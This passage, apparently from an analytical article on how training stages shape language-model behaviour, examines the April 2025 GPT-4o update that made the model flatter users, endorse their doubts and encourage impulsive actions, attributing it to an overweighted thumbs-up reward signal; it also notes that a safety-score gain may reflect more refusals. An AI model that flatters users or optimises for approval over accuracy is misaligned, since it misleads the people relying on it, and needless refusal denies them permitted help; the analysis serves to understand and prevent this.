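| Factual recall (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

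DPO raised the chat score by 9.5 points, and extending reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps brought it back to its starting level. Factual recall also rose with DPO and then fell. The recall score measures whether the model knows a fact, not whether it will maintain that fact when a user objects. The chat score varies by about 1.2 points between runs and the recall score by much less, so these changes are unlikely to be noise.

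The longer run raised safety by almost 15 points, though the developers don't mention this in their summary of that run. A single safety score can't show how much of the gain came from refusing more requests. Tests of the finished model would also have missed DPO's temporary effects.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce these effects. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

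The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made the effects worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

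Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI chose the positive user results over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a weak check on the new reward because both measured much the same thing. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the results it examines in such trials. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a trial that counts thumbs-up ratings.

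### Signal, weight or algorithm?

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. That is partly a fault in the signal, since a rating given right after an answer can't reflect whether following the advice turned out well. OpenAI's later account puts more emphasis on how the signals combined.

An example shows why the weight could matter so much. Suppose a user is wrong, and the reference model is equally likely to correct them or agree with them. The primary signal scores the correction 1 point higher, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 2 points higher. If developers add the thumbs signal to the primary signal with weight w, the correction leads by 1 − 2w points.

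| Weight on thumbs signal | Correction's lead | RLHF target (β = 0.2) agrees | RLHF target (β = 2) agrees | Best-of-4 agrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 5% | 43% | 6% |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 88% | 55% | 94% |

The thumbs signal is biased in both rows, but it does no harm while the primary signal outweighs it. Once the weight passes 0.5, all three targets favour agreement, and the method and β determine only how strongly. (With more varied answers, β can also change the direction, as in the earlier example of charming agreement.)

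OpenAI's account fits this picture best. The new signal was known to favour agreement, and it came to have too much influence relative to the primary signal. Neither account gives any reason to blame the reinforcement-learning algorithm, and another method trained on the same combined scores could well have had the same problem. But OpenAI published no weights and no results for the update without the thumbs signal. Restoring the old model removed every change, so the recovery doesn't show which one caused the problem.

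The new signal, based on thumbs ratings, may not have involved Bradley-Terry. Each rating applies to a single answer, and OpenAI doesn't say how it turned ratings into rewards. Who chooses to rate an answer could matter more than any formula for comparisons. OpenAI also acknowledged that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, one default personality can't suit everyone.

### The limits of attribution

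Stage-by-stage releases show what happened when a developer applied DPO to a particular checkpoint with particular data, but not what PPO or rejection sampling would have done instead. Finding that out requires training again from the same checkpoint with one component changed, as Blank and colleagues did when they swapped the teachers used for the DPO pairs. Their student models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they say the mechanism they found may not fully explain sycophancy in larger models.

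An earlier model's preferences can also enter a later model through supervised data that the earlier model generated. Outsiders can't trace this influence because the developers of those earlier models haven't published their full training recipes.

Outsiders have neither GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints nor its training data. Even with both, they would have to retrain the April update twice to separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal from the effect of its weight, once without the signal and once with the signal at a lower weight. OpenAI has not reported either run.
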